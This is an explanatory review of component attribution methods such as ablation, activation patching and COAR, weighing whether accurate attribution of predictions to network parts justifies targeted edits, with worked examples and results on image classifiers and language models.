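# Does accurate attribution to model components justify targeted edits?

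## Components, ablations, attributions and edits

Component attribution divides a neural network's prediction among the network's parts, giving each part a score for its contribution. Model editing changes how a trained network behaves on some inputs while keeping its behavior the same on the rest, without training it again from scratch. Researchers often use attribution to decide what to edit. To stop an image classifier from calling a pen a keyboard, or a language model from reciting a private address, they need to know which parts to change, and attribution seems to identify exactly those parts.

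Anyone can check an attribution by switching off some parts of the network, running it, and comparing the output with the predicted one. Some attributions pass this check fairly well, but researchers disagree about whether that is a good enough reason to edit the network at the high-scoring parts.

### Splitting a network and switching parts off

A neural network is made up of many simple functions, each with numbers (weights) set by training. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) represent the network as a graph and call every node that has weights a component. The analyst chooses how much of the network each node covers. In the many image classifiers built from convolution filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the picture, a single filter is a natural component. Shah and colleagues count 2,306 filters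 in ResNet-18, a small classifier of this type, and 22,720 in the larger ResNet-50. For a vision transformer, a newer design, they used single rows of the weight matrices as components, which gave 82,944.

The main components of a language model are attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately and consist of thousands of neurons. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts neurons. The choice of unit determines the smallest part an experimenter can switch off.

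Ablation means switching a component off. Later layers still take input from that component, so the experimenter has to supply a value in place of its normal output. Zero ablation sets either the component's output or, as Shah and colleagues do, all of its weights to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with the component's average output over some dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different, randomly drawn input.

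Setting a component's output to zero is the easiest way to ablate it, but zero doesn't inherently mean "no information". If a neuron's output is around 5 on every input, a zero is far outside the range the next layer normally receives. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), an early attempt to remove unwanted behaviours from a model by cutting connections inside it, raises the same concern. Averages and resampled values usually stay closer to the normal range, but they remove only what varies across the dataset and keep what is constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) considers this an advantage, because it lets an experimenter study one narrow task and ignore grammar in general. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros harmed convolutional networks significantly less than averages did.

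The measured effect of an ablation can come partly from the value substituted for the component's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of the component's information about the particular input, from spoofing, the harm the substitute causes downstream. Spoofing happens when the substitute makes the model process the input as if it were a different one, or when it is inconsistent with the other components' outputs. To isolate deletion, they use optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that hurts the model's performance least. Zeros, averages and resampled values carry no more information about the input than that constant does, so any extra loss they cause must come from spoofing. On a task in which the small language model GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name, optimal ablation of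 the median component caused 11.1% of the loss caused by zero ablation, 17.7% of that caused by resample ablation and 33.0% of that caused by mean ablation. Roughly nine tenths of the loss measured by zero ablation for that component therefore came from using zero as the substitute.

Shah and colleagues, who use zeros, acknowledge that ablation systematically shifts the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on an input) away from their usual distribution, rather than removing a component. An attribution predicts how this shift changes the output.

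Even copying in activations from real inputs can create a combination that no natural input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in two dimensions in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that for one class of inputs, a pair of activations always lies within a disc of radius r. If we take the first value from the disc's rightmost point and the second from its topmost point, each value is natural, but the combined point lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. This is harmless if later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use, because the intervention can then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) looks for signs of this in ordinary models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most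 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons operating outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one deliberately restricted type of intervention on a grammar task. Liu and Chen's test can miss cases where every neuron stays in range and only the combination is unusual, so these figures are closer to lower bounds than estimates.

### Scoring the parts

Let f be a number computed from the model's output on one example z. For a classifier, Shah and colleagues use the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class, so f is positive when the model is right. The component counterfactual f(z, C') is the value of f after ablating the set of components C'. Without ablation, the value is f(z, ∅), where ∅ is the empty set.

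A component attribution tries to forecast f(z, C') by simple addition. Each component i gets a score wᵢ, there is one constant b, and the forecast is

f(z, C') ≈ b + the sum of wᵢ over the components left in place.

Ablating a set of components should lower the output by the sum of their scores. If three components have scores of 2, 1 and −0.5, then ablating the first and the last should lower the output by 1.5. Here, an attribution is faithful if these predictions are correct for ablations that were not used to produce the scores. Shah and colleagues' own method, COAR, gets its scores by regression on many random ablations.

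Older methods take components one at a time. Leave-one-out ablates a single component c and records f(z, {c}) − f(z, ∅), the effect of losing c while the rest of the model is intact. This takes one run of the model per component and per example.

Activation patching does something similar with activations copied from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers save the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then run it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's output replaced by the saved version. They measure how far the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, and repeat this for each component. Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, the procedure picks out components that deal with the landmark, not those that merely register English text.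 Copying activations from an altered prompt into a normal run shows which components the behaviour needs, while copying normal activations into an altered run shows which are enough to restore it.

Patching every component of a large model separately takes a lot of compute, and attribution patching approximates the results with much less. If a is the component's activation, δ the change that patching would make, and M the output as a function of a, then activation patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching estimates this difference as ∇M · δ, where ∇M is the gradient of the output at a. *AtP* (2024) describes how two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once.

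A gradient-based estimate is accurate only where M is nearly linear. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the leading error is ½δᵀHδ, where H holds the second derivatives of M, and that this curvature comes mostly from the network downstream and hardly at all from the patched component. The error can be large. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the approximate scores accounted for only 27% of the variance in the exact ones. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, have since cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a fact-completion task. They add that accurate scores for isolated components do not guarantee anything about ablating many together.

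Shah and colleagues point out the family resemblance. Leave-one-out is close to activation patching, except that it works on weights.

### Changing a model, and judging the change

A targeted edit is meant to change a model's behaviour on a target set of examples and leave its behaviour on a reference set unchanged. An ablation edit does this only by permanently ablating chosen components. A weight-writing edit replaces some weights with new values, which are computed with a formula or found by training only those weights. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the activations each time the model runs. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Weights to Activations* that steering is local and reversible.

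The boundaries are less sharp than the names suggest. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write all such changes to a layer in one formula. A layer normally turns its input h into Wh + b, with W a matrix of weights and b a constant vector, and a changed layer computes

(W + ΔW)h + (b + Δb).

Weight-writing edits change W and sometimes b. Steering changes only b, so it adds the same offset for every input. Zeroing a row of W also fits the formula, with ΔW equal to minus that row. An ablation edit is therefore a very restricted weight change, with one available setting per component. Shah and colleagues concede that ablation alone is probably not the best way to edit a model, and say they use it to find out what attributions are useful for.

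The usual tests of whether an edit succeeded come from knowledge editing, which changes single facts in language models. Suppose an edit is supposed to make a model place the Colosseum in Paris. In the terms of *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), the edit is reliable if the model answers "Paris" to the prompt that the editor used. It generalizes if the model also answers "Paris" when a user words the question differently, and it has locality if the model still places the Pantheon in Rome. In practice, each test is scored as a percentage. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) combines the three scores by their harmonic mean, so one low score pulls down the combined score. The scoring can be lenient, since an edit counts as effective there if the new fact becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than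 both.

For ablation edits Shah and colleagues have a stricter-looking definition. Let C_edit be the set of components that the edit ablates. The edit is (ε, δ)-effective if

- the average of |f(z, C_edit) − f(z, ∅)| over reference examples is at most ε, and
- the average of |f(z, C_edit) − f(z, ∅)| over target examples is at least δ.

(This δ is a threshold, unrelated to the δ of patching.) Both averages run over whole distributions of examples, so an edit that works only on the few examples the editor looked at does not qualify. But the definition is loose in two ways. It uses absolute changes, so an edit that made the target examples worse instead of better would still satisfy it, and the editor has to get the direction right separately. The average change can also be small when a few examples change a lot. If the output shifts by 10 on one reference example in a hundred and not at all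 on the others, the average change is 0.1.

### From a forecast to a decision

An attribution is faithful if it accurately predicts component counterfactuals on held-out ablations. Does a faithful attribution justify expecting that an edit at the components it singles out will work, carry over to new inputs, and leave everything else unchanged?

An attribution estimates how a model's output would change if certain components were ablated. An editor has the inverse problem of finding which components to ablate to produce a chosen change. A ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters has 2 to the power of 22,720 possible sets to ablate, which is too many to try, so one might hope to find the right set by simply sorting the filters by their attribution scores.

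The evidence behind the scores is narrower than that use of them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an ablation or patching result supports a claim about the intervention that the experimenter performed, on the kind of prompts that the experimenter tried. It does not establish that the ablated part is *the* mechanism, or that the effect will hold elsewhere. Getting from "this attribution predicts ablations" to "edit here" takes four more premises:

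1. The prediction holds for the set of components that the editor actually chooses.
2. The edit is the same operation as the one the attribution predicted.
3. The reference set covers what matters.
4. The edit removes the behaviour and does not merely hide it.

Shah and colleagues measure faithfulness as an average over many randomly drawn sets of components, but an editor chooses a set deliberately, so the average may not hold for that set. The problem is worse for scores from experiments that ablate one component at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two components joined like an OR gate, where either is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablating just one changes nothing, even though ablating both removes the behaviour. Self-repair, in which other components make up for an ablated one, has much the same effect.

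Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that single patches can completely miss an interaction between two heads. Let head A feed head B, and summarise their outputs by the numbers a and b. Patching A lets B recompute, so in the simplest case the pair moves along a line b = ma + c. Patching B leaves A at its normal value a₀. We can add a multiple of (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) to any theory of how the two heads affect the output. This term is zero on both lines, so the predicted result of every single patch stays the same, but the predicted effect of changing both heads is different. This proves only that such hidden interactions are possible, and real heads may not have them. For one well-studied pair in GPT-2, Kadu and colleagues changed both heads and found that changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only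 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

An ablation edit automatically satisfies the second premise if the attribution came from the same kind of ablation. A weight-writing edit doesn't automatically satisfy it, nor does an ablation edit based on patching scores. In the idealised model of *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), patching a component moves the decision in proportion to the difference between the component's values on the two inputs, while ablating it moves the decision in proportion to its value on the current input. Neither quantity limits the other, so a component can flip the answer when patched but look dispensable when ablated. A weight-writing edit also has to target the right weights. Activation patching finds where information takes effect as the model runs, and *Weight Patching* (2026) treats finding the weights that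 supply that information as a separate task.

A reference set only samples what a model can do, and a poor sample can make an edit look clean. A common shortcut is to run MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before and after editing. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), most editing methods left scores on MMLU questions close to those of the unedited model, while questions written to detect unintended changes separated the methods much more clearly. Li and Subramani's results suggest how much damage a narrow reference set can miss. When they ablated the heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for one task, accuracy on that task dropped about as much as when they ablated the components that mattered most for another task. The effects of ablating sets of single neurons were far more specific to the task.

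The clearest cases of hiding come from unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent, a common method, on a Llama model until it got none of the targeted questions right. They then retrained it on a tenth of those questions, and accuracy on the others recovered to 68%. By their attribution scores, the neurons that supported the old answers had largely kept their influence, and the method had made other neurons suppress them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason: the last stage of a model can keep knowledge out of its answers while the earlier layers still encode it. How much this matters depends on what the edit is for. Hiding is probably enough to fix a misclassified pen, but it isn't enough to protect a private address in a model that anyone can download and retrain.

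Researchers disagree about how many of these premises they need to worry about. One view is that an attribution that accurately predicts the effects of ablations is enough to justify an edit, at least when the edit is itself an ablation. A second view is that finding where a behaviour takes place, for instance with the patching method called causal tracing, does not show where to edit. A third view is that editing at the right place works, provided the editor knows the true location rather than an estimate of it.

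## How an attribution is fitted and how well it predicts

The view that an accurate attribution is enough to edit a model rests mostly on COAR (component attribution via regression), which Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024. An experimenter damages a network at random tens of thousands of times, records how one prediction changes each time, and fits a linear formula to the results.

### From random damage to scores

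COAR handles one example at a time, such as a single photograph.

1. Draw a random set of components to ablate. Every set has the same size, a fixed share α of all the components.
2. Set the weights of those components to zero, run the network on the example, and record the correct-class margin (the output f from the previous section).
3. Repeat with fresh random sets until there are m records.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which components were left on.

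For record j, let xⱼ be a vector with a 1 for each component left on and a 0 for each ablated one, and let yⱼ be the margin. The regression finds the scores w and the constant b that minimise

the sum over all j of (b + w · xⱼ − yⱼ)².

The product w · xⱼ is the sum of the scores of the components left on, so this is the additive forecast from the previous section with fitted values for the scores. The procedure uses only ordinary runs of the network and no gradients. Each photograph requires its own records and its own regression.

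A made-up network with four components shows what the regression does. Components A and B do the same job, and either one is enough. That job is worth 6 points of margin. C adds 3 points and D does nothing. With everything ablated the margin is −4, so the intact network has a margin of 5. If we ablate two components at a time, there are six possible sets:

| Ablated | On/off vector (A, B, C, D) | Margin | Fitted forecast |
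|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A and D | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 4 |
| B and C | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B and D | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 4 |
| C and D | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 |

Least squares gives A, B and C a score of 3 each and D a score of 0, with b = −2. When A and B are removed, for example, the forecast is −2 + 3 + 0 = 1. The true margin is −1, because A and B do the same job and losing both is much worse than losing one. No additive formula can reproduce all six rows, and this one gets as close as any. The correlation between its forecasts and the true margins is 0.73.

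The fit determines only the differences between the scores. Two components stay on in every run, so adding 1 to all four scores and subtracting 2 from b leaves every forecast unchanged. Here it's natural to give the idle component D a score of 0. The scores for a real network can be shifted in the same way whenever all the ablated sets are the same size. The shift doesn't change the ranking of the components or the correlation between forecasts and outcomes among sets of the same size.

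### What a score means

In the made-up network, COAR gives A the same score as C, but leave-one-out would not. Ablating A alone doesn't change the output, because B still performs the same function, so A and B both get 0 and only C gets 3.

A's 3 points come from the difference between runs that ablate A and otherwise identical runs that ablate D. When B is also ablated, the margin is −1 without A and 5 without D, a difference of 6. When C is also ablated, the margin is 2 either way. The average difference is 3, which equals the gap between A's and D's scores. In general, when the sets cover all possibilities evenly, the gap between two COAR scores is the average difference between ablating one component and ablating the other, taken over random choices of what else is ablated.

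Shah and colleagues describe a component's score as an estimate of how the output would change if that component were ablated. This is right on average for a network in which a random 5% or 10% of components are already ablated. In a ResNet-50 with 5% of its filters ablated, each score estimates the effect of ablating one filter when about 1,135 others are also ablated. The effect can be quite different in the intact network, and someone who edits the model by ablating only three filters is working on a nearly intact network.

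The share α therefore affects what the scores measure. Suppose A and B are two filters in that ResNet-50 that again do the same job, worth 6 points. B would be missing in only about 5% of the runs that ablate A, so each filter would get a score of roughly 0.3. Random ablation detects backups that leave-one-out misses completely, but it gives them low scores when α is small.

A large α is also a problem, because a badly damaged network may no longer resemble the original. Ablating 15% of the filters significantly reduced the accuracy of the ResNets that Shah and colleagues tested, though the vision transformer was less affected. They set α to 10% for their small classifier and 5% for the larger models.

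### How well the forecasts hold up

The main experiments cover three image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 dataset has small pictures in ten classes, and the much larger ImageNet dataset has photographs in a thousand classes.

| Model and dataset | Components | Share ablated | Records per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
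| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 200,000 |

The regression has about 22 records for each score in the first model but only 2.4 in the third.

To test the scores, Shah and colleagues drew new random sets of components, ablated them, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the forecasts and the true margins for each test image. They then averaged the correlations across images. A correlation of 1 means that the forecasts plotted against the margins fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. All the sets in one comparison are the same size, so a method can't score well just by predicting that ablating more components lowers the margin. Correlation ignores scale, so forecasts that were all exactly twice the true margins would still score 1.

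COAR beat four simpler methods on every model and at every share of components ablated. One was leave-one-out, with the sign of the earlier formula reversed so that a helpful component gets a positive score. Another, gradient-times-parameter, uses a gradient to estimate the leave-one-out effect. The other two, neuron conductance and internal influence, adapt a gradient-based technique for finding the important parts of an input. On ResNet-50, with 5% of the filters ablated, COAR's average correlation was 0.65. Leave-one-out came second with 0.34.

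The square of the correlation is the share of the variance that the forecasts explain. When a random 5% of ResNet-50's filters are removed, that share is about 42% for COAR and about 12% for leave-one-out. Even after the best possible rescaling, the typical error of a COAR forecast is about 76% of the error from guessing the average margin every time, compared with about 94% for leave-one-out. COAR's result is impressive for a formula that ignores every interaction among 22,720 filters, but it gives only weak assurance that the forecast for any particular set of filters will be accurate.

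The scores also predict best when about as many components are ablated as during fitting. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.74 when 10% of the filters were ablated, as in fitting, and fell to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. On ResNet-50, scores fitted with 5% ablated did better than scores fitted with 10% ablated when predicting the effects of small ablations, but worse for large ones.

Results were broadly similar for other image models. The correlation was 0.65 for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 for a single-layer network. On CIFAR-10 training images and corrupted test images, it ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. For a ResNet-50 that classifies chest X-rays, it was 0.7 with 5% of the filters ablated and 0.6 with 10%. The output in that test was the score for an enlarged heart instead of a margin.

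Shah and colleagues also applied COAR to two small language models. In GPT-2, they treated 64,512 weight vectors as components and ran the model on 1,000 synthetic children's stories, with 200,000 records per story. The output was the margin of the correct next word, averaged over the whole story. Scores fitted with 2.5% of the vectors ablated had a correlation with the outcomes of 0.85 when 2.5% were ablated, 0.83 at 5% and 0.89 at 1%. In Phi-2, which answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, each component was a block of ten weight vectors. The correlation was 0.66 at both 2.5% and 1%, and 0.58 at 5%. GPT-2's correlations may be higher partly because a mean over hundreds of words probably responds more smoothly to damage than a single answer does.

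All of these figures come from setting weights to zero. Shah and colleagues also refitted the scores for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 after halving the activations of the chosen filters instead. The correlation stayed above 0.75 for most ablated shares between 1% and 40%. The new scores were similar to the old ones and also predicted the results of zero ablation, so the scores don't depend on switching the filters off completely. But halving moves activations part of the way to zero, so we can't tell from this check whether replacing them with averages or with values from other inputs would give the same scores.

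### The cost, and what later work has changed

Each record requires one run of the model, and scoring the filters of ResNet-50 for a single photograph takes 100,000 records. Editing takes more runs because it involves comparing scores across many examples. To make the model forget one class, Shah and colleagues used 10 target images and 50 reference images, which comes to 6 million runs at 100,000 per image.

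Fewer records are often enough. On CIFAR-10, using a fifth of them lowered the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65. On ResNet-50, a fifth is 20,000 records, fewer than the 22,720 ablations that leave-one-out needs to measure each filter separately, and COAR still predicted better than leave-one-out.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes COAR as a linear approximation method. It also covers methods that perturb components directly and methods that use gradients. Later work has used ideas from all three.

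Gradients reduce the computation most. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024) scores individual weights in image generators that build a picture over many steps, where collecting COAR's records would take too much computation. Each weight's score is its value multiplied by the gradient of an objective that measures how well the model produces a given concept. One forward and one backward pass cover every weight. Apart from the sign, this is the gradient-times-parameter method that COAR had beaten on image classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues found that it approximated the measured changes well in their models, but it is still an estimate from the slope at a single point.

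Scoring fewer, larger components is another way to reduce computation. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) fitted COAR's regression to the attention heads of ten models that answer questions about pictures. It used 10,000 records per example and replaced only what a head reads from the picture, substituting an average over other pictures. On held-out records, the correlation exceeded 0.88 and the explained variance exceeded 77% for every model. These figures are much higher than those for ResNet-50, but the two tasks are hardly comparable, because a head is a far coarser unit than a filter and this ablation doesn't change what the head reads from text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one example took about 0.81 hours on a single graphics processor.

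Kim and colleagues ablated 75% of the heads in each run, many times the share that Shah and colleagues used. They had first ablated single heads and found little. In one model, no head accounted for more than 5% of the output in 80% of cases, probably because of self-repair, in which other heads compensate for the missing one. Ablating three quarters of the heads also removes most of these backups, which makes a head's own contribution easier to see. When more than half the heads were ablated, the resulting scores identified smaller groups of heads that could restore most of the output.

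*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cuts the number of ablations much further by assuming that only a few heads matter for a given skill. It uses Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most scores to exactly zero and can therefore fit far more scores than there are records. Each record is a language model's accuracy on a batch of problems, such as 100 school mathematics questions, rather than its result on a single example. Shah and colleagues had suggested that choosing the random sets more carefully might make COAR more efficient, and Bair and colleagues found that it helps to ablate every head about equally often.

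Methods were compared on a Llama model with 1,024 heads by ablating the five heads that each method ranked highest. Ablating the heads chosen after 100 random ablations lowered mathematics accuracy by 40.6 percentage points, averaged over three attempts. With 300 random ablations, the drop was 52.4 points. Testing every head once took 1,024 evaluations and led to a drop of 47.9 points. A greedy search, which repeats the full test for each choice, took 5,120 evaluations and led to a drop of 55.4 points.

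The fits that used few evaluations were less good at finding the exact heads. With 100 evaluations, they recovered on average half of the top two heads and a third of the top five, as ranked by testing heads one at a time. Bair and colleagues point out that two heads account for most of the damage, so the order of the rest is largely noise. Finding the top heads is a much looser standard than predicting the outcome of unseen ablations. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) fits 1,152 heads from only 200 random ablations and describes the additive formula as "a ranking heuristic", not an assumption that heads act independently.

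*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) drops the purely additive form to try to improve accuracy. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the records, which can represent effects that depend on combinations of parts, and then extracts the most important combinations. When the masked parts were words, sentences or image patches in the input, this method predicted model outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than Lasso, and it kept improving with more data after Lasso had levelled off. For attention heads, the paper tested how well the method chose which heads to remove, instead of how well it predicted outputs. Heads were removed from groups of three layers in a Llama model, and the models pruned with ProxySPEX answered history questions more accurately than those pruned with Lasso.

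The extra accuracy may not justify the extra evaluations when the aim is only to find a few important heads. Bair and colleagues compared a tree-based method, which used 500 evaluations to search 96 heads, with their additive fit, which used 300 to search all 1,024. The heads each method chose lowered mathematics accuracy by almost the same amount, 41.9 points for the tree-based method and 41.1 for the additive fit. However, Bair and colleagues gave the tree-based method only a tenth of its original number of evaluations.

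*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns to rank components by importance instead of making forecasts. Each training step picks a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-ranked components unchanged, and replaces the activations of the rest with those from a contrasting input. Gradient descent then adjusts the ranking to better preserve the model's original answer. Because k varies, the same ranking has to work for both small and large sets of components.

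The method leads a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures how strongly a model still prefers the right answer when only the top-ranked components keep their normal activations, averaged over sets of different sizes. Arora and colleagues note that this measure has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large sets, so they also tested how often the model still preferred the right answer, with more weight on small sets. The method's scores only rank components. Their sum doesn't predict the effect of an ablation, so COAR's correlation test doesn't apply.

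## The view that predictive attribution is enough to edit

Shah and colleagues built COAR to predict the effects of ablating model components. They treat editing as attribution in reverse, starting with a desired change and using the predictions to choose which components to ablate. If the predictions are accurate, most of the work of editing is already done.

### Working backwards from a forecast

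An additive forecast makes it easy to choose which components to ablate. Because the scores add up, ablating a set of components should lower the average output over a group of target examples by the sum of the components' average scores. An editor who wants to raise the target outputs as much as possible by ablating k components can therefore sort the components and pick the k with the lowest average scores, without searching through every possible set. If the forecast were exact, no other set of k components would raise the average target output more.

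The editor doesn't need to understand what the components do. A filter may respond to wire mesh, to diagonal lines or to several unrelated things, and the edit will still work as long as the attribution correctly predicts the effect of removing it. The editor also performs the same operation that the attribution describes, which is setting those weights to zero.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, defend the general principle that predictive power makes an interpretation fit to act on. They hold that an interpretation must at least be open to disproof and hold up on new data, but that it justifies an intervention only if it is also predictive. Their example is a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and one neuron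 makes the model choose the masculine *el*. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model is biased and someone may want to edit it. Or it might respond to men, in which case it only passes on a gender that the sentence states. Both readings fit the training data perfectly. To find out whether an edit is justified, a researcher needs sentences for which the two readings predict different things, such as one about a female doctor.

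Lee and colleagues want predictions about new inputs, but COAR passes a narrower test, predicting the effects of new ablations on the same picture. COAR fits a separate regression for each picture, so the scores for one photograph of a fence can't by themselves be used to draw conclusions about another. Lee and colleagues are also pessimistic about current tools. They say that intervening on one feature of a model often changes several behaviours, that the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and that several different features can seem to explain the same behaviour. They rate four common families of interpretability methods, which don't include component attribution, and find that none meets all their standards.

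### From scores to an edit

Someone who wants to change how a model handles fences in general has to get from a few scored pictures to all the others. COAR-Edit, the editing procedure that Shah and colleagues built on COAR, does this with a standard statistical test:

1. Collect a few target examples, S_T, and reference examples, S_R, and compute a COAR attribution for each.
2. For every component i, compare its scores on the two groups with a two-sample t-statistic, τᵢ.
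3. To raise the output on the targets, ablate the k components with the most negative τᵢ. To lower it, ablate the k components with the most positive.

The statistic is

τᵢ = (μᵢ(S_T) − μᵢ(S_R)) / √(σᵢ²(S_T)/|S_T| + σᵢ²(S_R)/|S_R|),

where μᵢ(S) is the average of component i's scores over the examples in S, σᵢ²(S) is their variance, and |S| is the number of examples.

The denominator of τ makes COAR-Edit less likely to ablate components whose scores vary widely between pictures. Suppose an editor has 10 target pictures and 50 reference pictures, and two filters that both average 0 on the references with a standard deviation of 0.3. On the targets, filter P averages −0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and filter Q averages −0.6 with a standard deviation of 1. P gets a τ of about −5.3 and Q about −1.9. COAR-Edit would ablate P first, although Q has the larger average effect, because Q's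 average could easily come from one or two odd pictures. With only one target picture, the target variance is zero, and τ measures how unusual a filter's score on that picture is compared with its scores on the references.

A high rank doesn't guarantee that an ablation will spare the references. A filter that averages −3 on the targets and −2 on the references can rank near the top if its scores are steady enough, and ablating it should shift both groups. The procedure also doesn't specify k. For some of the edits below, Shah and colleagues ranked the components by attribution but chose k by measuring the accuracy of edited models on a validation set.

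### Five kinds of edit

Shah and colleagues tried COAR-Edit on five problems, without any retraining.

| Problem | Components ablated | Result on the targets | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pen classified as a keyboard (ResNet-50) | 3 filters | Wrong before, right after | Average margins unchanged |
| Forgetting "chain-link fence" (ResNet-50) | 8 filters | Accuracy 66% → 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
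| Worst group in Waterbirds (ResNet-50) | 210 filters | Accuracy 64% → 83% | Average accuracy preserved |
| Worst group in CelebA (ResNet-50) | 26 filters | Accuracy 47% → 85% | Test accuracy down 5% |
| Planted backdoor (ResNet-18) | 25 filters | Accuracy 37% → 84% | Accuracy within 1% |
| Text placed on images by computer (CLIP) | 300 weight rows | Accuracy 51% → 89% | Accuracy on clean images preserved |
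| Real text in photographs (CLIP) | The same 300 | Accuracy 54% → 86% | As above |

The sample sizes in what follows come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives slightly different ones for the group and CLIP edits.

To correct a single ImageNet photograph, Shah and colleagues used it as the only target, with 50 random pictures as references. Ablating three filters changed the model's prediction from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". The pictures whose margins moved most, up or down, also showed pen-like objects, so the side effects fell mainly on pictures that resembled the target. They then corrected every validation picture that the model had got wrong, using a separate edit for each. The median loss of accuracy was at most 0.2%. At 0.2%, the model would get 100 fewer of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures right, which is a large loss for correcting one. The filters that these edits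 removed were mostly in the last few layers, and more than a quarter came from three of those layers. Ablating the filters at the other end of the ranking made the model misclassify pictures that it had got right.

In the fence edit, accuracy fell sharply on fences, with no comparable fall reported in any other class. The edit also carried over to two altered versions of ImageNet, including one made of sketches, and ablating 15 filters had a similar effect on each of three other classes: folding chairs, military uniforms and revolvers. "Forgetting" overstates the effect, though, because the edited model still gets 20% of the fences right, while random guessing among a thousand classes would get 0.1%.

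The two group edits deal with shortcuts that a model learned from its training data. The model did worst on waterbirds shown on land in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, and on blond men in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Shah and colleagues used 10 target pictures from the weak group in Waterbirds and 20 from the one in CelebA, with equal numbers of reference pictures from the other groups. The gains were comparable to those of specialised methods that retrain the model or rebalance its data. On CelebA, accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 84% to 90%, but accuracy over the whole test set fell by 5% from 96%, so the model's errors more than doubled. The edit is worthwhile only if the weak group matters enough to justify the extra errors.

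For the backdoor, they added a small blue square to half of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset. The model learned to classify pictures with the square as aeroplanes, and adding the square to the test pictures cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. The editor's examples were ten pictures, each with and without the square, which made a very clean contrast because the two versions differed in nothing else. The edit raised the correlation between the model's outputs on the two versions from 0.41 to 0.92, and heat maps of the ablated filters suggested that they responded to the square. However, the editor had to know what the trigger looked like, and someone who inherits a suspicious model usually doesn't have that information.

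CLIP classifies a picture by matching it to short descriptions, and text in the picture can easily mislead it. For example, sticking a label with the word "taxi" on a household object can make CLIP classify the object as a taxi. Shah and colleagues chose the 300 weight rows to edit using 25 pictures with and without computer-generated text. The edit recovered most of the lost accuracy on pictures they hadn't used, and it did nearly as well on photographs containing real written labels. This is the best evidence in the paper that an edit can generalize, because they chose the edit without using real labels.

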